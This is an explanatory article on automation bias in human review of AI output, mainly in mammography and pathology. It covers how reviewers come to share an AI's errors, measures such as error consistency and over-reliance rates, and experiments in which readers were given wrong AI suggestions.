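# How seeing an AI's output makes human reviewers share the AI's errors

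## What a human check adds and how it is arranged

In human review of AI output, a person judges a case that an AI system has also judged, usually with authority to depart from the AI's answer. This person is called the reviewer or, in radiology, usually the reader. Hospitals use human review for X-rays and tissue slides, courts for predictions of rearrest, and child-protection agencies for reports that a child may be in danger. Institutions often count the reviewer as a second check, separate from the AI. How separate the check is depends a good deal on whether the reviewer has already seen the AI's answer.

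In breast screening, a radiologist looks at four X-ray images, two of each breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared how three radiologists read 758 mammograms with and without a commercial AI system. They first read the mammograms without the AI. Six weeks later they read them again with the AI's output, which showed a score of up to 100 for each breast under the images and a coloured marker on the suspicious spot wherever the score reached 10. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found the first time and found 16 that they had missed the first time.

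The AI on its own missed 118 of the 379 cancers in the set, so the radiologists had many chances to be wrongly reassured. With the AI, they detected 23 fewer cancers overall but also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They would probably have missed some of the 39 cancers anyway, since a radiologist who reads the same image twice does not always reach the same answer.

### Sensitivity, specificity and BI-RADS

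Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases correctly called positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly called negative. Without the AI, the radiologists in this experiment had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. With the AI, their sensitivity fell to 75% and their specificity rose to 86%. Both figures moved closer to those of the AI alone, which had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%.

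A reader who recalls women more readily gains sensitivity but loses specificity, so either figure is hard to interpret alone. When other radiologists first read these mammograms in ordinary screening, their sensitivity was only 61%, at a specificity of 98%. Half the women in the experiment had cancer, compared with less than 1% of a screened population. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suspect that their readers gradually sensed how much cancer the set contained and became quicker to recall. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of detection software, the US FDA cautions that adding diseased cases to a study will probably change how readers perform.

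In many mammography experiments, reviewers give a grade as well as a yes-or-no answer. The standard scale is BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. The chances of cancer below come from *BI-RADS Classification*, a summary of the fifth edition of the BI-RADS manual.

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete; the reader needs more images or earlier ones | No assessment yet |
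| 1 | Negative | 0% |
| 2 | Benign finding | 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Under 2% |
| 4 (4A to 4C) | Suspicious | 2% to 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already proved | Known |

The current edition, the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025), splits category 0 in two, depending on whether the reader needs new images or old ones for comparison. Experimenters often merge categories when they score answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, counted categories 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as intermediate, and 4 and 5 as malignant, so a reader who chose 4 when the correct answer was 5 was still marked right.

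The grade also records how sure the reader was. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a five-step scale close to BI-RADS, and their second reader dropped flags more often at the less certain grades. In the session with the AI, this reader dropped the flag on 97 of the 201 mammograms they had flagged at grade 3, 5 of the 50 at grade 4, and none at grade 5.

### Why two checks catch more than one

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed a radiologist using a computer aid as an engineer would analyse a machine with a backup part. They gave two reasons why a second check helps. The first is repetition. Some misses are lapses of attention, and a reviewer is less likely to miss a spot in two looks than in one. The second, which they called diversity, is that each reader and each algorithm tends to get certain kinds of cases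 wrong, and these kinds may differ between them.

People and AI can be expected to make somewhat different errors. Human readers get tired and distracted. Algorithms do not tire, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes other weaknesses, such as trouble with data that differ from the training data and reliance on spurious shortcuts learned in training. According to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), human and AI errors overlap only in part. Strigini and colleagues pointed out that an algorithm that is unusually good at the cancers radiologists find hardest could therefore be very useful even if it did much worse on most others.

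The benefit of a second check depends on how much the two reviewers' errors overlap. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 20 of the same 100 cancers. If they miss entirely different cancers, together they find all 100. If their misses are independent, together they miss about 4. If they miss the same 20, the second check finds nothing new. Their separate accuracies are the same in all three cases, so a hospital cannot use those alone to judge how well the pair performs. It needs to know the joint error, meaning the cases on which both are wrong.

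A second check also adds false alarms. That is why, in the Swedish screening programme that supplied the 758 mammograms, if either of two radiologists flags a mammogram, two radiologists discuss it before deciding whether to recall the woman.

### Shared difficulty and influence

A reviewer and an AI can both get a case wrong even if the reviewer never sees the AI's output, because some cases are hard for both. The mammograms in the Swedish set show this shared difficulty. The radiologists who first screened these women, between 2010 and 2013, did not have this AI's output. Dense tissue, which can hide a tumour, made up 27% of the breast on average where those radiologists missed the cancer and 23% where they caught it. The averages were the same for the cancers that the AI missed and caught on its own.

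Influence is the other source of joint error. The reviewer would have judged the case correctly alone, but adopts the AI's wrong answer after seeing it. Most of the 39 lost cancers look like this, since shared difficulty can hardly explain why radiologists missed a tumour they had found themselves six weeks before. Influence can also prevent an error, when a correct suggestion draws the reviewer's attention to something they had overlooked, and the 16 gained cancers are the likely examples.

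Ordinary records of aided reading do not show whether a reader missed a cancer because the AI missed it or because it was hard to see. In a hypothetical set of 200 cancers, 100 are plain and 100 are faint. A reader and an AI, working separately, each miss 10% of the plain ones and half of the faint ones, and within each kind their misses are unrelated. The AI misses 60 cancers in all, and the reader misses 26 of those 60, or 43%. Of the 140 cancers that the AI finds, the reader misses 34, or 24%. The reader does far worse on the cancers the AI missed, despite never having seen its output. Strigini and colleagues warned that a class of cases that looks uniform may contain easier and harder ones, and that this mixture alone can make the reader appear to follow the machine.

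An experiment can separate the AI's influence from shared difficulty, where the same cases are hard for both the AI and the reader. The experimenter has readers judge the same cases with and without the AI's output, or plants wrong outputs on cases chosen in advance and compares the answers with those of readers shown correct outputs. The distinction also matters in practice because influence and shared difficulty need different remedies. Hiding the AI's output from the reviewer removes its influence on that judgement but does not reduce shared difficulty, which requires a different kind of algorithm or different evidence, such as an ultrasound scan.

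Safety arguments that count human review as a separate layer assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's. If an AI is wrong in 1 case in 100 and a reviewer working alone is wrong in 1 in 10, independence would mean that both are wrong in 1 case in 1,000. The true figure can be much higher, because the same cases may be hard for both and the AI's output may influence the reviewer. In a 2024 joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies noted that recent studies cast doubt on the premise that humans and AI will catch each other's mistakes.

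### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. The idea comes from aviation research. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, and used the term for errors that people make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking and checking. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong suggestion, and an omission error by missing something because the system did not point it out. On a mammogram, recalling a healthy woman because of a false marker is a commission error, and passing over a tumour that has no marker is an omission error. The two types overlap when the screen shows a score for every breast, because a low score beside a tumour is both a missing alarm and a wrong suggestion.

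Both errors appeared in a laboratory flight task. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students steer a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although they knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

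When asked afterwards, the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was really 94%, so blind faith does not explain their errors very well. The aid also improved average performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. But it also produced errors that unaided students hardly ever made, so a study that reports only overall accuracy can easily miss automation bias.

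Anchoring is the tendency of a value or answer seen first to pull later judgements towards it. It is an older finding and is not specific to machines. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it gave 65. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

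An anchor can work on people who place no trust in it, since no one could have thought the wheel's number was informative about the United Nations. People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same product written from 1 upwards gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. A reviewer's own first impression can therefore act as an anchor too, and an institution can choose whether reviewers form that impression before or after they see the AI's answer.

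In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) treat anchoring on an AI's output as one facet of automation bias. The two are hard to separate in practice, though anchoring is clearest in numerical estimates, where a reviewer can move partway towards the AI's figure without accepting it.

Tversky and Kahneman also observed that several pieces of evidence support a better prediction when they are independent than when they repeat one another. Yet people feel more confident when the pieces agree, and repetitive evidence agrees most. A radiologist who agrees with an AI after seeing its score provides this repetitive kind of evidence.

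### Concurrent, sequential and blinded reading

In concurrent reading, the reviewer can see the AI's output while first examining the case and, as the FDA describes it, can consult it at any time during the interpretation. The radiologists in the Swedish experiment read this way in their second session. To measure the output's effect on reviewers, an experimenter needs a separate session without it. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not remember the cases.

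In sequential reading, the reviewer examines the case unaided and records a judgement, then sees the AI's output and may revise that judgement. The FDA's guidance assigns this order to tools meant purely as a second reader. Each case yields one judgement from before the reviewer sees the output and one from after, within a single sitting. It matters a lot whether the software withholds the output until the reviewer has entered the first judgement, because a clinic may ask for this procedure but have nothing in place to enforce it. Strigini and colleagues pointed out that readers may then slip, perhaps unconsciously, into looking at the case and the output together.

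In blinded reading, the reviewer judges the case without seeing the AI's output, and the AI judges it separately. The Swedish experiment hid only the first radiologist's verdict from the second. In the AI session both could see the AI's verdict, so both were open to the same influence. Blinded reading also needs a rule for disagreements. A further person or a consensus discussion settles these, in a step called arbitration. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes two such rules from breast screening. Under one, the AI's result serves as the second read whenever it matches the first radiologist's, and a second radiologist reads the rest. Under the other, two radiologists read every mammogram as usual. An arbitrator then looks again at any that both cleared but the AI flagged, so an arbitrator who knows why a case was referred also knows the AI's answer.

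## Measuring the errors that human and AI share

A reviewer can stop an AI's mistake only on a case where the AI is wrong and the reviewer is right. How often both are wrong depends on two rates:

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(human wrong given AI wrong)

This identity always holds because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. Safety arguments that assume independence replace the last term with the reviewer's overall error rate, P(human wrong). Estimating the correct term requires knowing the right answer for every case. Reader studies are designed to include these answers, but court records lack them for defendants who stayed in jail and so had no chance to reoffend.

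### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI and a reviewer judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is wrong on 100 of them. Without seeing the AI's output, the reviewer is wrong on 35 of those 100 cases and on 165 of the other 900. After seeing it, the reviewer is wrong on 60 of the 100 and on 90 of the other 900.

| Invented data, 1,000 cases | Without the AI's output | With the AI's output |
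|---|---|---|
| Both right | 735 | 810 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 165 | 90 |
| Only the AI wrong | 65 | 40 |
| Both wrong (joint error) | 35 (3.5%) | 60 (6%) |
| Reviewer's errors in total | 200 (20%) | 150 (15%) |
| Joint error if errors were independent | 20 (2%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Error consistency (kappa) | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Seeing the AI's output makes the reviewer more accurate but less independent. The reviewer makes 75 fewer errors where the AI is right and 25 more where it is wrong. The AI is right nine times in ten, so the gain outweighs the loss, and a hospital that tracked only accuracy would see it improve by five percentage points. But the reviewer now catches 40 of the AI's 100 errors, down from 65.

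Whether showing the output helps depends on what the institution does with the answers. If the reviewer's answer is final, showing the output is better because it reduces wrong decisions from 200 to 150, though the AI alone would make only 100. If someone compares the reviewer's answer with the AI's and looks into every disagreement, the unaided reviewer is more useful, because comparing answers cannot reveal an error that both made. There are 35 such shared errors without the output and 60 with it. However, using unaided reviewers means more work, with 230 disagreements to settle instead of 130.

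### Error consistency

Joint error depends heavily on how accurate the two judges are, so it is hard to compare between studies. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, to correct for this. Their measure, error consistency, is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both judges are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often two independent judges with these accuracies would agree by chance, which is the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates. A kappa of 0 means the judges' errors are independent, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. A negative kappa means they share fewer errors than chance would produce.

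In the example, the unaided reviewer and the AI agree on 77% of cases (both right on 73.5%, both wrong on 3.5%). Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, so kappa is 0.03 / 0.26, about 0.12. When the reviewer sees the AI's output, observed agreement is 87% and expected agreement is 78%, so kappa is 0.09 / 0.22, about 0.41.

The same number can also be written as twice the covariance between two judges' correctness, divided by one minus their expected agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, interprets this form as a measure of whether the judges find the same items difficult. For one reviewer and one AI, the covariance is the rate at which both are wrong minus the rate expected if their errors were independent. In the example, it grows from 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

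Error consistency can be well above zero even when neither party has influenced the other. Geirhos and his co-authors had people and image-recognition networks classify pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.33 between people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. Among the ten human observers in *More Accurate, Less Human*, kappa averaged 0.49 across all pairs and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. A kappa of 0.41 between a radiologist and an AI therefore doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the AI. In the worked example, the evidence of influence is the rise in kappa from 0.12 to 0.41 on the same cases.

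In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) imagine a judge who copies another's responses some of the time and otherwise answers independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of copied responses; if not, the formula needs a correction factor. In the example, the corrected formula gives a copying share of 50%, which is the gap between the reviewer's error rate on the cases the AI got wrong (60%) and on the rest (10%). The aided reviewer's error rates match those of someone who copies the AI's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently, with a 20% error rate on the independent answers.

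But the formula also gives a copying share of 17% for the unaided reviewer, who had nothing to copy. Cases that are hard for both the reviewer and the AI produce the same pattern as occasional copying, so kappa alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

Kappa has other weaknesses. It cannot reach 1 when two judges differ in accuracy. In the example, it would be only 0.62 even if the unaided reviewer missed every case that the AI missed. It is undefined when both judges are perfect, and it is 0 when exactly one is, however inaccurate the other is. Estimates of kappa are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. They recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling the cases with replacement and recomputing kappa each time to see how much it varies. Medical experiments often have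 fewer than 400 cases. With 200 cases at the rates in the example, the AI would make 20 errors, and the comparison would depend on whether the reviewer shared 7 or 12 of them.

Kappa can also rise when reviewers become more accurate. Suppose a better display cut the reviewer's error rate to 30% on the cases the AI got wrong and 2% on the rest. Joint error would fall from the unaided 3.5% to 3%, and the reviewer would be wrong on under 5% of all cases. Kappa would still be about 0.36, three times the unaided value, because most of the reviewer's remaining errors would be on cases the AI also got wrong. A study needs to report joint error and the reviewer's total error alongside kappa.

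When a question has more than two possible answers, both measures also count cases where the reviewer and the AI are wrong in different ways. For example, if a patient has a cold but the AI says dengue and the doctor diagnoses influenza, both measures count a shared error, although comparing the two diagnoses would show that at least one is wrong. Studies with many possible diagnoses should count identical wrong answers separately.

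### Over-reliance and its denominators

Many experiments measure reliance more directly, by how people respond to the AI's suggestions. The simplest measure is how often the person's final answer matches the AI's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this includes people who would have given that answer anyway. In the example, the reviewer matches the AI 77% of the time without seeing its output.

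Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and a common way to measure it is

over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions followed / wrong suggestions shown

A narrower measure counts accepted negative consultations, in which the reviewer's first judgement was right but the reviewer changed it after wrong advice. To count these, a researcher needs the reviewer's judgement from before the advice. Suppose the reviewer in the example recorded the unaided answers first, then saw the AI's output and changed answers only to match the AI's. The reviewer would abandon 25 right answers and correct 75 wrong ones. A researcher could report any of the following rates from these same decisions.

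| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations among all assessments | 25 / 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Negative consultations among cases where first judgement and advice differed | 25 / 230 | 11% |
| Negative consultations among all switches to the AI's answer | 25 / 100 | 25% |
| Negative consultations among right first judgements that met wrong advice | 25 / 65 | 38% |
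| Wrong suggestions followed, whatever the first judgement | 60 / 100 | 60% |

Real studies differ in this way. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided assessments, participants switched from the right side of the threshold to the AI's wrong side. The team called these switches negative consultations and reported an automation bias rate of about 7%. But participants switched to the AI's side only 67 times in total, and 57% of those switches were wrong.

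The 7% rate is useful in practice because it measures how often decisions went wrong in this way. It is a poor measure of how easily people give in to wrong advice, because it also depends on how often the AI errs. If the AI made half as many mistakes and the pathologists behaved exactly as before, the rate would be about half as high. The most informative denominator for measuring susceptibility is the number of correct first judgements that were followed by wrong advice, since only those could go wrong in this way.

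Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 13 of which reported over-reliance, and found no settled definition. Researchers differ on how to classify cases where a person answers wrongly, sees wrong advice, and ends with a wrong answer. Some count these as over-reliance, some exclude them because the person may have taken nothing from the AI, and others call them "detrimental reliance". The choice matters most when the person and the AI have difficulty with the same questions, because such cases are then more common. In the example, they make up 35 of the 60 errors behind the 60% rate.

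The approach that leaves these cases out uses a pair of measures, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) apply in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*:

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / right first answers that met wrong advice

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers that met right advice

In the worked example, these are 40 / 65, or 62%, and 75 / 165, or 45%. A low value means over-reliance for the first measure and under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, for the second.

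The team's own experiment illustrates why it helps to keep the two separate. The researchers asked 46 people without special medical training to distinguish between colds, influenza and dengue fever using lists of symptoms and advice from two AI models. One model was trained on balanced data and the other mostly on dengue cases. With the balanced model, average self-reliance was 0.58 and AI reliance was 0.55. With the model that favoured dengue, self-reliance rose to 0.75 while AI reliance fell to 0.12. Participants resisted more of the bad advice, but they also rejected nearly all of the good advice that could have corrected them.

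All these counts require a single suggestion, a clear first judgement and one right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these conditions do not hold for large language models, whose users go back and forth over many turns and receive long texts that may be partly right. A doctor might accept a chatbot's reasoning but reject its diagnosis, or the reverse. The team suggests measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version, tracking reliance from turn to turn, and planting errors in controlled studies to see whether users check them. These methods are less mature than the counts above, and the amount of text a user keeps does not measure how much of it was wrong.

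### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a reviewer moved instead of whether they switched:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI suggests 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight of advice is 10 / 20, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice didn't change the estimate, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it in full.

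If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so these cases drop out of the analysis. The weight can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the pathologist moves from 20% to 15%, away from the advice of 40%, the weight is −0.25. If they overshoot to 45%, it is 1.25. A small gap between the first estimate and the advice can produce an extreme weight. A pathologist who starts at 39%, sees advice of 40% and ends at 43% has a weight of 4, even though the estimate barely changed. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can distort the average.

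They used an alternative that divides the size of the move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1 but ignores direction, so the pathologist who moved away from the AI, from 20% to 15%, would score 0.17, as though they had followed it slightly.

The team also ran a regression that predicted the aided estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The AI's estimate got a weight of 0.44, and the pathologist's got 0.55. The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. The first estimate is an imperfect reading of the slide, and the AI's estimate contains further information about the true value, so the AI's estimate would help predict a pathologist's second estimate even if the pathologist had never seen it. A group that estimated twice without the AI would have shown how large this effect is, but the experiment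 had no such group.

### Why a study needs unaided readings

A common shortcut is to show reviewers the AI's output on every case and compare their accuracy when the AI was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. The gap is usually large, but not all of it is automation bias, because cases that are hard for the AI also tend to be hard for people.

The medical magazine Patient Care reported figures from a mammography study of older software that marked suspicious areas. The figures cover visible masses in women who developed cancer within a year. Without the software's help, radiologists detected 82.7% of the cancers it had marked and 37.4% of those it had left unmarked, a gap of 45 percentage points. With its help, they detected 83.1% and 30.1%, a gap of 53 points. Most of the gap was therefore present before radiologists saw the marks, and the software mainly changed the detection of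 unmarked cancers, which fell by about 7 points.

This effect is still harmful, but the shortcut would have made it look seven times as large as it was. The nearly unchanged figure for marked cancers matters because, if it had fallen too, the radiologists might simply have become more reluctant to recall women. Signal detection models of advice-taking separate that kind of shift from the ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue.

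### What each study design can identify

The Swedish mammogram experiment was a crossover study with a six-week wash-out period between its two sessions. This design lets experimenters compare the same reader's errors with and without the AI's output, separately for the cases the AI got wrong and for the rest, so differences in skill between groups of readers don't affect the comparison. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed data of this kind from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. They cautioned that common methods of assessment may miss ways that a computer aid makes decisions worse. For instance, an average effect near zero may combine help on some cases with harm on others.

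A crossover measures individual changes of mind less reliably. Some of the 38 negative consultations among the pathologists may reflect ordinary inconsistency between sessions, since a pathologist who estimates 24% in one session and 26% two weeks later crosses the threshold. Practice or memory may also have affected the aided session, because all the pathologists worked alone first. A stricter crossover has half the readers start with the AI, though these readers may then remember its answers when they work alone.

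Randomly assigning readers to work either with or without the AI's output avoids these memory and practice effects, since each reader sees each case once. Comparing the two groups' error rates on the cases the AI got wrong measures the output's average effect on those cases. Because readers vary in skill, this design needs many more of them. It also cannot identify negative consultations. If 35% of the unaided group and 60% of the aided group are wrong on the AI's errors, the output caused a net rise of 25 percentage points, but the comparison doesn't show which readers would have been right without it.

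A good AI makes few mistakes, so an experimenter who waits for them gets little data. The experimenter can instead plant errors, showing each case with a wrong output to some readers and a right one to others, at random. This also keeps the AI's errors from being linked to the difficulty of the case, so the difference between the two groups of readers is an effect of the suggestion. Without an unaided group, however, the experimenter can't separate the harm from wrong suggestions from the help from right ones. Suppose readers are right 80% of the time after a right suggestion and 50% after a wrong one. Nearly all of the effect is harm if their unaided accuracy is 78%, but most of it is help if their unaided accuracy is 55%.

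Experiments with planted errors are also a poor measure of how often reviewer and AI will both fail in practice. An invented mistake may be easier or harder to spot than a real one, and frequent mistakes may change how much people trust the AI. The disease experiment by von Felten and colleagues used real model errors but selected them so that half of all advice was wrong, although the two models erred on only about 18% and 27% of their test cases. This provided enough wrong advice to measure reliance well, but it may also have made participants warier than users of the actual models would be.

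That experiment also collected judgements before and after the advice, as in sequential reading. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. The design ties each change of mind to a particular suggestion and leaves little room for the inconsistency that builds up over weeks. When the first judgement and the advice agree, though, it can't show whether the person relied on the AI or merely confirmed their own view. Some revisions may also come from the second look rather than the advice, and only a group that looks twice without advice can rule this out. Because everyone has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, the results may not apply to concurrent reading.

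Reviewers' first judgements on a case may not be independent of the AI, even when they make them before seeing its advice. As participants worked through the 60 cases with the model that favoured dengue, they increasingly chose dengue before seeing its advice on each case. With the balanced model, their initial answers shifted towards the common cold, which was the most common of the three diseases. Participants had apparently learned from the AI's earlier answers which diseases to expect. A before-and-after comparison treats these initial answers as unaided, so it misses this part of the AI's influence. Detecting it requires a group that never sees the AI, or at least a set of judgements made before participants first see its output.

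## Mammogram readers given wrong suggestions

Some researchers have shown mammogram readers made-up AI errors, while others have taken a working system and filled a test set with cases it was known to get wrong. The made-up errors have produced larger effects, but the real ones are closer to what a hospital would face.

### Made-up BI-RADS categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The mock-up appeared to evaluate each image and then displayed a heat map of the result, as pictures in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of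 the next 40 wrong.

The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The figures for months of experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Error consistency (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
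| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.56 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.54 |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, an inexperienced radiologist typically got 2 right and a very experienced one got 5 or 6. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, averaging 4.0 on the team's score for this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

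The team did not report the last column, which is calculated from the published averages. The system was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers and the system were both right on 0.7 × 0.797, or 56% of cases, and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.802, or 24%, so observed agreement was 80%. Chance would give 55%, so kappa is 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 11% of cases. Including the 10 opening cases would lower the system's error rate to 24% but barely change kappa, which would be 0.52 for the inexperienced readers and 0.36 for the very experienced.

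Because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, this overlap should owe little to some mammograms being hard for both AI and humans, unless the researchers put the errors on harder mammograms. These kappa values don't apply to other systems. If the same inexperienced readers were just as easily misled by a system that erred on 10% of cases, kappa would be about 0.35. The calculation also counts any wrong category as a shared error, even if the reader's category differs from the one suggested.

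A more serious weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the 60-point gap in the inexperienced group includes help from correct suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones. That help seems to have been large. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists with five months of practice were about as accurate as those with more than ten years, which they probably could not have done alone. They rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2.

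Sánchez says the experiment has strong internal validity, which seems generous for a study with no unaided readings, but is cautious about applying its figures to practice. Twelve errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient's care depended on the answers. On this view, the experiment shows that radiologists can be swayed by wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening. The frequent errors may have made some readers warier, while the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged trust.

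A later experiment used subtler errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 study that Filippo Pesapane led at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and then, at least a month later, with an AI's suggested categories. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. When radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding, they followed the altered category in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it after a first reading, they abandoned a correct answer for the altered one in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

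These rates are well below those in the Cologne study by Dratsch's team, but they measure different things. The Cologne figures include every wrong answer given after a wrong suggestion. The 34% includes only changes from right to wrong, and its denominator includes any cases where the first answer was already wrong, so the rate among correct first answers was at least 34%. The 36% may overstate the suggestions' effect, because adjacent categories are easy to confuse and some radiologists would probably have chosen the altered one without any prompting.

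The Milan team says its results show how wrong advice influences readers, but do not estimate how often this happens in screening. Half the mammograms showed cancer, and all the readers worked at one centre. A third session added heat maps to the suggestions and roughly halved both rates, though the fixed order of the sessions makes it harder to attribute the drop to the heat maps alone.

Information that doesn't come from an AI can also bias radiologists. *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Branch, Santana and Hegdé, 2022) found that anchoring on earlier diagnostic information can lead them to overlook cancers.

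### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In the Cologne and Milan experiments, the reader received a category for each mammogram. Older software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), only marked areas that might deserve a closer look. Its makers intended it to prevent oversights and left interpretation to the reader. When CAD fails on a cancer, it omits the mark or puts it in the wrong place rather than giving an explicit wrong answer, and the typical result is an omission error.

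The experiment that exposed this problem followed up a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) program. On average, the program had made no significant difference to the 50 professionals in that trial. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined how likely readers were to miss a cancer that the program had missed. The trial contained only about 16 such cancers, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases. It included 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had failed to mark correctly.

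The researchers took care to hide how badly the program would do on the new set. It had the same number of cases as each set in the trial and only slightly more cancers. The program's rate of false marks was also within the earlier range. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial then read the cases with the program's marks. On average they recalled 52% of the women with cancer, and they did particularly badly on the cancers the program had failed to mark.

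The researchers could not tell from this result whether the missing marks had misled the readers or the tumours were hard for both the software and people to see. They therefore gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers. This group had significantly higher sensitivity, and the difference was greatest for the cancers without a correct mark. The difficulty of the cases therefore cannot fully explain why the first group missed cancers.

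Because the second experiment was an afterthought, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The aided group had 12 radiologists and the unaided group only six, with more radiographers or breast clinicians, though the researchers considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications. If radiologists are the better readers, this imbalance should have favoured the aided group, which did worse. A difference in habits is harder to rule out. Everyone in the aided group had used the program in the trial, when it missed only about three cancers in ten, and may have learned to expect a mark on most tumours.

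The readers had also been told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the program's output. The marks were on a separate paper printout, but nothing forced readers to finish with the films first. If they followed the instruction, they dismissed something they had noticed because the program had not marked it, but if they didn't, they may never have searched the unmarked areas properly. The recall decisions alone do not show which happened.

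Later laboratory work had similar results. *The message matters*, a 2024 paper on how CAD presents its recommendations, summarises several experiments in which people missed more cancers when a CAD mark was absent or misplaced than when they had no CAD at all. Wrong marks also produced more false alarms in those experiments, but recent work with experienced readers has not repeated that result.

### A commercial system's own mistakes

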